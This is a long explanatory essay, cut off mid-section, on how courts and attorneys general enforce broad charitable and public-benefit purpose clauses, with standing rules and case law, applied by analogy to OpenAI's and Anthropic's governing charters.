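# How courts and regulators enforce broad public-benefit purposes, and what this means for AI developers

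## What a purpose clause is and who answers for it

A purpose clause is the sentence in an organization's founding document that states what the organization exists to do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since April 2020 the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation has given its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a for-profit company. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Ordinary charities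 usually have more modest purposes. The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, a small grant-maker in Delaware, exists to give money to charitable causes and to provide "educational activities and scholarships in the areas of marketing and broadcast journalism". *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), a ruling by a magistrate of Delaware's Court of Chancery, quotes that wording from a petition by the founder's widow.

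Both AI companies have rewritten their clauses. OpenAI's 2015 certificate, which the nonprofit attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, gave the specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also stated that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". An outsider could check whether OpenAI had funded research or published code, though "when applicable" gave it wide discretion. The 2020 wording names an outcome for the whole world, which is much harder to check. Anthropic's clause changed less. Simon Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions up to 2024 use newer wording.

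### The legal forms

How tightly a clause binds, and whom it binds, depends on the kind of organization that adopts it.

| Form | Owner | Who appoints the leaders | Intended beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | No private owner; trustees hold legal title to the property for the purpose | The founder at first, then whoever the trust document names, or a court | The public, or some section of it |
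| Nonprofit corporation | None; the corporation owns its assets and nobody owns the corporation | Members, if it has any; otherwise the sitting directors | For a charity, the public or some section of it |
| Benefit corporation | Shareholders | Usually shareholders, unless the charter gives the power to someone else | Shareholders, the people whom the business affects, and the stated public benefit |

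"Charity" covers both the charitable trust and the nonprofit corporation with charitable purposes. Most charities in California are corporations. The choice matters because trust law is stricter, as the Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The case concerned a family foundation set up as a corporation in 1931. Delaware's attorney general argued that charitable trusts and charitable corporations serve the same ends and that judges should hold them to the same standard. The court disagreed. The founder of a trust ties the money to the terms of the trust document and puts the trustees under rules that all but forbid dealings in which they have a personal stake, while the founder of a corporation gives the money outright for the corporation's purposes and accepts more flexible rules. By contrast, the American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, an influential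 restatement of the law, sets out, as far as possible, a single law for charities of every legal form.

OpenAI's early papers show how a charity can run without owners. The certificate provided for no stock and no members. The bylaws OpenAI filed with it did create members, who had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. But the members were the directors themselves, so under either document the board chose its own directors.

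The Marks Foundation, for example, had no director, officer or member left when its only director, Stephen Marks, died in May 2022. His widow apparently kept it going, and in August 2023 she gave about $80,000 of its money to charities. She later asked the court to recognize her as director from that date. Wright recommended refusing because Marks had owned no interest in the foundation that could pass to his estate, and the statute she relied on did not allow the court to backdate an election. A court could still appoint her for the future, and the attorney general had no objection to that.

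A benefit corporation does have owners. In Delaware, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those the company affects and its stated public benefit. Anthropic is a benefit corporation, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a board elected by stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of a for-profit benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the two have the same mission.

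The term "public benefit corporation", or PBC, has different meanings in Delaware and California. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines it as "a for-profit corporation". In California it means a nonprofit. The California Corporations Code's *Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation* (1979) section treats "nonprofit public benefit corporation" and "public benefit corporation" as the same term. The founding articles of such a body must include a sentence disclaiming "the private gain of any person", which Keith Paul Bishop reproduces in *Must A Nonprofit Abnegate Private Gain?*. California's nearest for-profit equivalent is called a "benefit corporation". The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI uses both senses on its first page. One recital describes OpenAI's new "for-profit public benefit corporation", and the next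 refers to the attorney general's duty to protect the assets of "public benefit corporations", meaning charities. Below, PBC always has the Delaware meaning.

### Why a charity needs a public enforcer

If the directors of an ordinary company waste its money, the shareholders have a financial motive and a legal route to object. A charity has no one in that position. The people who would have received next year's scholarships do not know they would have been chosen, and when the beneficiary is humanity, hardly anyone has a claim that differs from anyone else's. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* quotes the American Law Institute as saying that because a charity has "no identifiable beneficiaries to enforce fiduciary duties", those who run it owe their duties to its purposes, whereas trustees of a private trust owe theirs to particular people. Someone other than the beneficiaries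 therefore has to enforce a charity's duties.

In England that was the Crown. The sovereign was *parens patriae*, "parent of the country", and therefore the guardian of charity, and the attorney general acted in court on the sovereign's behalf. Jersey, an island that belongs to the British Crown, still works this way, according to *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*.

The English Parliament's *Charitable Uses Act* of 1601, also known as the Statute of Charitable Uses, opens with a list of purposes for which people had given land and money: relief of the aged and poor, care of maimed soldiers and sailors, schools, the repair of bridges and sea walls, the marriages of poor maids, and the ransom of captives. Parliament found that fraud, breach of trust and negligence had kept much of this property from going where the donors intended. The Act allowed the Lord Chancellor to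 commission the local bishop and other people of good character to investigate. Any four of them could take evidence before a jury of twelve, order the property put to its proper use, and make those who had broken the trust pay compensation. Anyone who felt wronged by an order could appeal to the Chancellor. Parliament exempted the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, the cathedrals, and hospitals and free schools whose founders had already appointed overseers.

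The commissions eventually gave way to the "information", a suit that the attorney general brought at the request of a private person. Gifts outside the statute, such as those for religious purposes, had already depended on this procedure. It was so convenient that by the end of the seventeenth century it was used to enforce all charitable trusts, according to *The Preamble to the Charitable Uses Act, 1601* (1969). The list in the preamble outlasted the commissions. Parliament had not meant it as a definition of charity, but the courts made it one in 1804, in *Morice v. Bishop of Durham*. A version survives in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, which lists relief of poverty, education or religion, health, governmental purposes, and "other purposes beneficial to the community". A purpose like OpenAI's can fall under that last category.

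American states took over the Crown's role and gave it to their attorneys general. OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because it incorporated there, and to California's because it operates and holds charitable assets there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general, who is elected by Delaware voters, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

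The weakness of this arrangement has long been clear. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's attorney general complained that beneficiaries had to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official to vindicate their rights". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that state law puts that burden on the attorney general, and that stricter rules for directors would not help because someone would still have to enforce them. A regulator's inaction, whatever the reason for it, can also change the legal position. The court said that if directors approve a deal in which they have a personal interest and the attorney general does not challenge it, the attorney general has in effect ratified it for the beneficiaries.

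The PBC statute provides for no such official. Under the Delaware Code, a director owes no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding may sue over the balance the board has struck. If Anthropic's directors neglected the long-term benefit of humanity, no member of the public could sue them for it under the statute.

### What directors owe, and how far courts look

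Directors and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they manage something for other people or for a purpose, and the law imposes duties on them because of that role. Two of these duties are generally agreed on.

The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Board Member Duties & Responsibilities*, California requires directors to use the care, "including reasonable inquiry", that an ordinarily prudent person would use in a similar position. A director who votes to buy a building without asking what repairs would cost has probably not met this standard.

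The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests a director serves. In *Oberly*, the family foundation had exchanged its shares in a company called Alleghany, and all four of the foundation's directors personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock. This conflict did not make the exchange unlawful, but because no neutral director could approve it, the four had to prove to a judge that the price and their own conduct were fair to the foundation. The trial judge found that the foundation had received more than it would have from the available alternatives.

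Whether directors owe a third duty, of obedience to the purpose, is disputed. Suppose the board of an animal shelter spends the shelter's funds on an adult literacy program. If the directors researched the program well and gained nothing from it, they have not obviously breached the duties of care or loyalty, narrowly understood. They have breached a duty of obedience, if there is one, because the money was for animals. Linda Sugin, a law professor, has argued for treating obedience as a separate obligation. Faul and Kumaran, in *Unruly Boards*, would abolish it as a standalone duty because they consider it impractical and largely redundant, but would keep it as a principle underlying the other two. *Obedience as the Foundation* raises the concern that, because a charity has no private owners to fall back on, removing the duty in its strong form could leave the fiduciaries themselves in control,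 free to use the assets for any charitable purpose they liked.

The disagreement may matter less in Delaware than it seems. The Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", though it did not use the word "obedience". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers. In its 2025 memorandum with the California Department of Justice, OpenAI likewise agreed that the nonprofit's board owes fiduciary duties to the mission, the public beneficiaries and the corporation.

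The business judgment rule limits how far courts enforce all of these duties. The State of Delaware describes it as a set of presumptions under which a court will not second-guess a decision later, even if it proves unwise, as long as most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act with due care and in good faith. A medical charity whose board takes expert advice, puts its whole budget into one line of research and gets nothing for it has broken no duty. The *Oberly* court applied the same restraint to charities. Fred Kirby, who ran the family foundation, had made his wife and children members and concealed this for two years. He then removed his siblings from the board and filled it with his wife and children. The court left the new board in place because nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that he had profited.

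### Valid clauses and provable breaches

Whether a broad purpose clause is too vague to be valid is a separate question from whether anyone could show that the organization had breached it.

A purpose can be broad and still be legally valid. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware nonprofit founded in 1953, has a purpose that the Delaware Court of Chancery described in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* as the "advancement of human knowledge within the limits of the established sciences", which excludes very little. A PBC has to name a "specific" public benefit, but under the statute almost any positive effect on some group other than the stockholders counts. The traditional test for charities requires a public benefit and a purpose that a court could, in principle, control and reform if necessary. It does not specify how often a court would find anything to correct.

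Breach takes more, and the Kirby case gives a useful comparison. The foundation's certificate called for at least three members and for vacancies to be filled "as soon as practicable". Fred Kirby had been the sole member for eleven years. The court had no difficulty in finding that this was too long, since it had a number and a deadline to hold him to. (He still escaped any penalty, because he had filled the seats by the time of the trial and the delay had done the foundation no harm.)

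OpenAI's purpose clause contains no number or deadline. In 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business, a plan it later dropped. *Not for Private Gain* argued that ending this control would violate the purpose, because building AGI was never the mission and the nonprofit's control kept profit subordinate to the mission. OpenAI argued that its unusual structure made it hard to attract the investment and staff it needed to pursue the mission. Both sides could appeal to the same clause. *Not for Private Gain* also cited OpenAI's conduct, including rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of the company's computing power to its safety team. A court can establish such conduct as fact, but to prove a breach of purpose, a plaintiff would have to show that it palpably and identifiably threatened the benefit to humanity. The directors could answer that speed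 was their honest, informed judgment of how best to secure that benefit.

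## How courts decide what a broad purpose requires

A court must decide what an organization's purpose means before it can decide whether the organization has breached it. Sometimes the court must first decide whether the wording is definite enough to enforce.

### When a purpose is too vague

The classic example of a purpose that failed is *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. In her 1801 will, a woman left the rest of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. In 1804 Sir William Grant held that this was not a charitable gift and that the money belonged to her next of kin. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the decision in 1805.

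Lord Eldon reasoned that a court must be able to supervise a trust, both by correcting trustees who misuse the money and by carrying out the trust itself if they die. In a private trust, named people can tell the court what the trustees owe them. A charity has no such people, but the Crown could bring the case, and the legal meaning of "charity", based on the 1601 list, let a judge tell a charitable payment from any other. "Benevolence and liberality" had no such legal meaning. If the bishop had given a lavish present to a rich friend, that would have been liberal, but no judge could have said whether it broke the trust.

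This is why a gift "to charity", with no further detail, is valid although it is hardly narrower than the gift that failed. By contrast, in *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson*, the House of Lords held void a gift by will to "charitable or benevolent" objects of the executors' choosing. Because of the "or", the executors could have spent everything on objects that were benevolent but not charitable.

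OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in different ways. OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, and its articles, as quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, rule out "the private gain of any person", so a judge would read "benefits all of humanity" within the limits of charity law. Anthropic is a company with shareholders, not a trust, so the rule in *Morice* does not apply to it.

### Working out what the words mean

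Courts interpret a valid purpose by looking at the founding document, the circumstances in which the founders wrote it, what the organization has told donors and tax authorities, and what the organization has done since. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal used most of this evidence in a dispute over a Los Angeles hospital.

A Catholic nonprofit corporation had run the Queen of Angels Hospital since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a private operator for 25 years, with options for 20 more, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor in east and south central Los Angeles. California's attorney general objected that the corporation held its assets primarily to run a hospital. Under California law, all the assets of a corporation organized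 solely for charity are subject to a charitable trust for its stated purposes, so the court had to decide what those purposes were.

The corporation's articles listed several purposes, including medical treatment "of every kind and character" and "acts of Christian charity particularly among the sick and ailing". The court agreed that free clinics fit both descriptions, but it read these broad phrases alongside the rest of the document. The corporation's name included the word "hospital", and the first purpose on the list began and ended with running one. The clause on revenue was written on the assumption that the hospital would continue while other charitable work developed around it. The articles did not mention clinics. The court concluded that the corporation could do many other things but had to keep running a hospital.

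The court also held that the corporation's conduct bound it further to its original purpose. The corporation had operated a hospital continuously for 44 years, and its existing clinic was inside the hospital and drew on the hospital's resources. It had told California's tax board that it was in the "business of running a hospital", said much the same to federal and county tax authorities, and asked the public for donations for the hospital. The corporation could either keep the hospital and its assets, or give up the hospital and pass the assets to the successors that its articles named, starting with a hospital in Santa Barbara.

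The court was willing to assume that the clinics were a good idea, but the issue was whether the articles authorized the new use, not whether it was "equal to or better than" the old one. The court relied on an earlier case in which the California Supreme Court allowed a suit to stop an osteopathic college from becoming a conventional medical school, though nobody had suggested that conventional medicine was less worthy of support.

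*Queen of Angels* was easier to decide than most disputes over purpose would be, because the two sides agreed on the facts and anyone can see whether a hospital is open.

### When the board changes the purpose

A charity's board can often amend a purpose it finds too narrow. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had to decide what happens to the money the charity already has when its purpose is amended.

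The founders of Hahnemann Hospital incorporated it in 1892 to practice homeopathy. It had no building until about 1940, when a trust set up by Mary Ida Converse paid for one. In 1984 the board agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company, and in September 1985 it rewrote the corporation's purposes so that the corporation could make grants instead of running a hospital. The new purposes covered hospitals, convalescent homes and "any activity that promotes the health of the general public".

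The attorney general argued that a charity may amend its purposes only in ways that further its "dominant charitable purpose". The court declined to read that limit into the statute and suggested that he take the idea to the legislature. But the court did limit how Hahnemann could spend money from earlier gifts. When Hahnemann accepted Converse's money, it had written the terms of her trust into its bylaws and promised never to amend the bylaws inconsistently with them. Those terms provided for hospitals and, if a hospital became unwise or impracticable, for convalescent homes, so the board would breach its duty if it spent her money on public health in general. The board would also breach its duty if it spent the proceeds of unrestricted gifts made before the amendment on that purpose, because those donors could rely on the bylaws too. Hahnemann could spend later gifts on the new purpose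 if that purpose was otherwise valid.

The holding rests on those unusual bylaws, and the court called the relationship between the hospital and the trust "unique". But the court also rejected Hahnemann's broader argument that a charity could amend its purposes to anything charitable and then spend all its assets on the new purposes. The court reasoned that the public could then never be sure its donations would go to purposes similar to the original ones. It agreed with the attorney general that, for example, people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection.

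### Cy pres and the Buck Trust

Trustees who cannot amend a donor's terms on their own can ask a court to change them under cy pres (Norman French for "as near as possible"). According to *Charitable Gift Economy* (Tait, 2015), the trustees file a petition and notify the attorney general. The court then asks whether there is a valid charitable trust, whether its purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and whether the donor had a general wish to benefit charity beyond the particular purpose. If all three are true, the court chooses a new purpose close to the old one. For example, a court changed the terms of a fund to help travelers who came through St. Louis on their way to settle the West, because there was no longer a frontier to settle.

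The Buck Trust was a much harder case because its purpose could still be carried out. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) reports that her main asset was a block of oil shares that the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for more than $253 million, and by 1987 the trust was worth about $450 million. Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the country. Some of the money went to cultural programs and a bicycle path (Los Angeles Times, *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*).

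The San Francisco Foundation distributed the trust's income and also served four other counties. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation recalls giving far more each year in Marin than in the other four combined. Its rules allowed it to change a donor's terms without going to court, but only if its distribution committee agreed unanimously. In January 1984 the committee voted four to two for a change, with one abstention, so the foundation asked a court to change the terms under cy pres.

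The trust was valid, and Buck's will showed a general wish to benefit charity because it provided for other charities to receive the money if her purposes failed. Nobody seriously argued that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, so the case depended on whether it was "impracticable". The foundation argued that the restriction had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" because of the fund's size, Marin's wealth and the greater needs of neighboring counties.

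The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in the other counties. In July the foundation gave up and agreed to hand the trust over to a new Marin organization. But 46 objectors continued to argue the case, so Thompson still had to rule, and in August he denied the petition.

Thompson reasoned that the legal question was whether the trustees could carry out the purpose in Marin, and that greater need elsewhere did not make that any harder. Tait quotes the decision as stating that neither "inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability". Thompson also found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it turned out to be worth, though John Simon, a Yale professor, had argued that someone surprised by so large a windfall might have wanted to share it with Marin's neighbors. Another reason was that the foundation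 had accepted the trust knowing how much the money had grown.

The foundation's own records also weakened its case. In January 1983 its director had written that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would for at least five years. A consultant it hired reported that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. To prove inefficiency at trial, the foundation had to present its earlier grants in Marin as poor value, which infuriated the charities that had received them. The trust paid more than $12 million in fees to the lawyers on all sides.

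The decision is a weak precedent because a trial judge made it and nobody appealed. Dale argues that the foundation was always likely to need an appeal, because its case depended on changing the law. Reformers eventually changed the law by other means. Tait describes how the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted, and the Restatement of Trusts added "wasteful" to the grounds for cy pres. Delaware's statute has a similar provision. Under the Restatement, a purpose is wasteful when the fund far exceeds what the purpose needs, and its drafters specified that a merely "better use" for the money is not enough. A foundation that made the Buck argument today would have to show that Marin had too much money, not just that Oakland had too little. The restriction remains in force, and the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* puts the trust's current value at over $1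 billion.

The settlement required 20% to 25% of the money to go to between one and three permanent projects, based in Marin but operated for the benefit of "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. In 1987 Thompson had to choose among 21 proposals, including an institute for world peace that wanted $2 million a year and a center for urban estuaries that wanted $2.7 million. He chose a center on aging, an institute on alcohol and drug problems, and an educational institute. Judges can evidently apply very broad wording when they have concrete proposals and the choice is theirs, but they are more reluctant to overrule a board that has already chosen.

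### How much benefit a court can demand

In *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), the Upper Tribunal considered how far a regulator or court may go in telling a charity's trustees how much good to do. The Council represented about 1,270 private schools, about 980 of them charities, with an average fee of £12,558 a year. In 2008 the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, had published guidance under which charities must not "unreasonably" restrict the opportunity to benefit on the basis of people's ability to pay. The Council challenged the guidance as wrong in law.

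The tribunal held that a school is not a charity if its constitution confines it to children whose families can afford the fees. A charitable school must provide more than a token benefit for the poor. Beyond that, the trustees decide, within the range of decisions that trustees could properly make in their school's circumstances. The tribunal deliberately avoided calling this a test of reasonableness because it did not want the Commission or a court to impose its own idea of what was reasonable.

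The tribunal was more precise about which benefits count. Bursaries count, and so does sharing teachers or a sports hall with state schools. Opening the sports hall to the general neighborhood does not count, because it does not advance education. A school with luxurious facilities must expect closer scrutiny of what it does for everyone else.

England's attorney general had also asked the tribunal about several hypothetical schools. The judges said that one, which charged everyone £12,000 a year and appeared to exclude the poor in practice, would fail unless the situation was temporary. They declined to give definitive answers about the others, because a tribunal judging a real school would want to see its accounts, business plan, staff pay and class sizes.

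Some commentators treated the ruling as a victory for the schools, but *Passing the test* (Holt, 2011), written from the Commission's side, argued that it vindicated the Commission's careful approach to the law. Both views are partly right. The Council lost its argument that trustees need only consider what to do for those who cannot pay, and the Commission lost on who decides how much is enough. The tribunal limited its reasoning to educational charities, so the ruling can serve only as an analogy for a purpose like OpenAI's.

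### The AI companies' clauses as a worked example

The conclusions below apply these methods to OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses by analogy and are not court holdings.

OpenAI's clause names only an outcome, so it has no equivalent of the hospital in *Queen of Angels*. Anthropic's clause names an activity, developing and maintaining advanced AI.

OpenAI's clause also lacks the word "safe". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. But a court that followed *Queen of Angels* would look at what OpenAI told the tax authorities. In its 2022 federal tax forms, according to The Fletcher School, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission statement in a form it filed in late 2025 omits both safety and financial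 return. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that the words changed "to serve the same goal", which it planned to pursue mainly by trying to build safe AGI. Delaware's attorney general has described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology, according to Delaware News (2025). This is good evidence that "benefits" includes safety, but not of how much safety the clause requires.

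Past practice could help either side. OpenAI has had a for-profit subsidiary since 2019, so it would be hard to argue that selling AI products is itself a breach. But OpenAI also states that the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit, and a court could treat that control as part of how OpenAI has understood its purpose.

OpenAI changed the wording of its purposes in 2020. Under the reasoning in *Hahnemann*, money that donors gave before then might still be subject to the 2015 purposes, including the language about open source. This is uncertain because the Massachusetts decision depended on Hahnemann's bylaws and does not bind courts in California or Delaware. Elon Musk's lawsuit also raised the question of whether gifts to OpenAI created a charitable trust.

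Much of this does not apply to Anthropic. It has investors rather than donors, and its assets are not subject to a charitable trust, so it would not need cy pres to change direction. A court interpreting its purpose would have the charter and whatever the company had told its investors.

| Possible act | OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Giving assets to insiders for nothing in return | Clear breach | Clear breach of ordinary duties to the company, whatever its purpose |
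| Giving up all work on AI for an unrelated good cause, without changing the clause | Clear breach | Clear breach |
| Releasing a model that the directors expect to cause a catastrophe, for the sake of revenue | Clear breach | Clear breach |
| Cutting safety tests short to beat a competitor | Arguable breach | Arguable breach |
| Letting only customers who pay high prices benefit | Arguable breach | Matter of judgment |
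| Permanently ending the development of advanced AI because it is too dangerous | Matter of judgment | Arguable breach |
| Keeping models closed, or building them fast in the belief that a careful developer should be first | Matter of judgment | Matter of judgment |

A board can fail the test on gifts to insiders without being dishonest, as *Queen of Angels* shows. Besides leasing out the hospital, the board had agreed to pay $200 a month for every nun in the order over 70, whether or not she had ever worked there. The payments were meant to settle the order's $16 million claim for the nuns' past services. The trial judge found that the order had made the claim in good faith but that it had no basis, and the appeal court agreed that the deal was invalid.

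The OpenAI Foundation can fund medical research alongside its work on AGI, just as the hospital could run a clinic. If it gave up its AGI work altogether to buy malaria nets, it could not defend itself by showing that the nets saved more lives, because that argument failed in the Buck case.

Directors who approved a release they expected to end in catastrophe would clearly be in breach, but that expectation would be difficult to prove. The evidence would have to come from test results, emails and board minutes. For OpenAI Group, such records would carry more weight because, under its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, its board may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Minutes that showed directors weighing revenue against a known danger would therefore be damaging in themselves. Whether shortening safety tests is a breach is more debatable, because the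 directors could reply that the tests they dropped would have found nothing.

The schools case suggests that the minimum required access to the technology is low. A free version of ChatGPT available to large numbers of people is surely more than a token benefit, and a court would probably leave pricing decisions above that minimum to the board. If only wealthy customers benefited and the OpenAI Foundation did nothing for anyone else, the attorney general would have a reasonable case based on the words "all of humanity", though Anthropic's clause does not contain the word "all".

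The two companies' positions are reversed if they decide to stop building AI. OpenAI's board could conclude that AGI would benefit humanity most if nobody built it for now, and nothing in its clause rules that out. Anthropic could defend a temporary pause just as easily, as part of developing AI "responsibly". A permanent halt would be harder for Anthropic to reconcile with its commitment to "develop and maintain" AI, although its directors could argue that the clause's main purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, which takes priority.

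OpenAI's broad wording would also make cy pres difficult to use. A school can have more money than it can sensibly spend on its pupils, but it is hard to imagine a fund so large that spending it for the benefit of all humanity would be wasteful. The purpose would not easily become impossible either, because even if another company built AGI first, the OpenAI Foundation could still try to make sure people benefited from it.

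## Who is allowed to sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim. Courts decide standing before the merits, so someone with good evidence that a charity has abandoned its purpose can lose without a judge weighing that evidence.

### The default rule

Under the traditional American rule, only the attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's purpose. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport*, Norcott (1997) quoted the Delaware decision in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, under which the attorney general has "the exclusive power" to bring such suits. People who might benefit from the charity cannot sue, and neither can a donor who kept no rights over the gift.

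Courts give two main reasons for limiting who can sue. The first is the fear of nuisance suits. New York's highest court wanted to prevent "vexatious litigation" by people who have no tangible stake in the charity and have not investigated it properly, according to *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). A charity for the benefit of humanity would have billions of potential plaintiffs, and it would have to pay lawyers to answer each one who sued.

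The other reason is that the public needs a single representative. Suppose one person sued an AI charity to make it publish its models and another sued to make it keep them secret. Either judgment would affect everybody, and neither plaintiff would have the authority to speak for the rest, as an attorney general does. Goodwin (2005), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, also sees some value in an official who can choose not to act. Donors' restrictions last forever, and the attorney general lets the charity adapt by leaving an outdated one unenforced.

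The standard objection is that nobody else can step in if the attorney general does nothing. Goodwin accepts that attorneys general find it virtually impossible to monitor how every charity uses its restricted gifts. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Guerrero (2023) recounts that California's attorney general told the state's Supreme Court he could not "work alone", at a time when the state had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets. An attorney general can also investigate and then apply the wrong test, as happened in the case that gave California's directors the right to sue.

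### Fellow directors

That case, on which the *Queen of Angels* court later relied, was the dispute over the osteopathic college. In 1961 most of the 26 trustees of the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons voted for steps toward turning it into a conventional medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general opposed the suit. He said that he had reviewed the changes and found that they "would not be detrimental to the public interest", and that he had not given the three permission to sue.

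Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect" because the college could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them. The attorney general had also stated, in the pleading that used this test, that he had no information on whether the trustees were diverting assets.

The court held that the three trustees could sue. The worry about harassing lawsuits hardly applies to trustees, because there are few of them and they already have a legal duty to manage the charity. They are also the most likely to find out about a breach. Traynor added that the attorney general would still have to be a party, so the public would keep its representative. One judge, McComb, dissented, arguing that a board acts by majority and that the legislature had given only the attorney general the job of correcting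 a charity.

In 1978 the legislature allowed others to sue as well. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets the following sue over a breach of charitable trust: the corporation itself, or a member on its behalf; an officer; a director; anyone with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets; and the attorney general or a person the attorney general authorizes. Section 5233 has a similar list for deals in which a director has a personal interest. Under section 5223 a director can also ask a court to remove another director for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority.

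These rights would mean little if the other directors could end a lawsuit by voting the plaintiff off the board, as the defendants tried to do in *Turner v. Victoria*. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, which her late partner had founded. His disinherited son threatened to contest the trust that was to fund the foundation, and the trust settled with him at a cost of $15 million, with $9 million going to him and the rest to taxes. Turner, the only director who had opposed a settlement, sued her four colleagues in May 2017. At that November's board election, the four nominated one another for reelection and nobody nominated her.

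The lower courts dismissed her claims, comparing her to a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf and loses standing on selling the shares. The California Supreme Court reversed in 2023. Guerrero explained that the shareholder statute covers suits that a plaintiff has "instituted or maintained", whereas the charity statutes refer only to a director who may "bring an action". Shareholders who sell their shares also no longer have money at stake, but most charity directors never did and joined because they cared about the founder or the cause. The court did not decide whether the settlement with the son was improper.

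Under *Turner*, a director is protected only if she sues while still on the board. A majority that expects a lawsuit can remove a dissenter before she files, and a director who resigns in protest gives up the right to sue under these sections. The District of Columbia has been more permissive. In 2015 its Court of Appeals let former directors sue a charitable corporation because their interest differed from that of the general public, according to *Protecting Donor Intent*, a 50-state survey by Philanthropy Roundtable, a group that campaigns for donors' rights.

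### Donors and settlors

Donors know better than anyone what they wanted, and some keep track of how their gifts are used. Whether they can sue depends heavily on the state and on how they made the gift.

In *Herzog*, a foundation gave the University of Bridgeport in Connecticut $250,000 to match money the university had raised. The gift was for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields, and the university used it for nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the university then mixed the scholarship money with its general funds and spent it.

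The Connecticut Supreme Court threw the case out without deciding whether this was true. The foundation had reserved no right to take the money back or redirect it, so under the traditional rule it had no right left to enforce. The foundation relied on a statute that lets a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent, and argued that a right to consent was pointless without a right to complain. The court replied that the drafters of the model law behind the statute had explicitly said a donor could not enforce a restriction. They worried that a donor who kept control of a gift might lose the tax deduction for it. A dissenting judge objected that the ruling let charities get away with "double crossing the donor" unless an elected attorney general chose to act.

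A New York court reached the opposite result in *Smithers*. In 1971 R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center in its own building, away from the hospital. He stopped paying in 1978 because he thought the hospital was breaking its word, and completed the gift in 1983 only after it accepted his restrictions in writing. He died in 1994, and a year later the hospital announced that it would sell the building and move the patients into a hospital ward. His widow, Adele, demanded to see the accounts, and the hospital admitted that it had been moving money out of the center's endowment.

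The attorney general made the hospital return nearly $5 million. But in 1998 he agreed that it could sell the building and put just $1 million of the proceeds back into the fund. Adele Smithers sued as representative of her husband's estate, and the attorney general asked the court to dismiss her case. His newly elected successor first reversed that position and supported a hearing on the sale. He then negotiated a better settlement, under which all the net proceeds would go to the center's purposes, and argued, as his predecessor had, that she had no standing.

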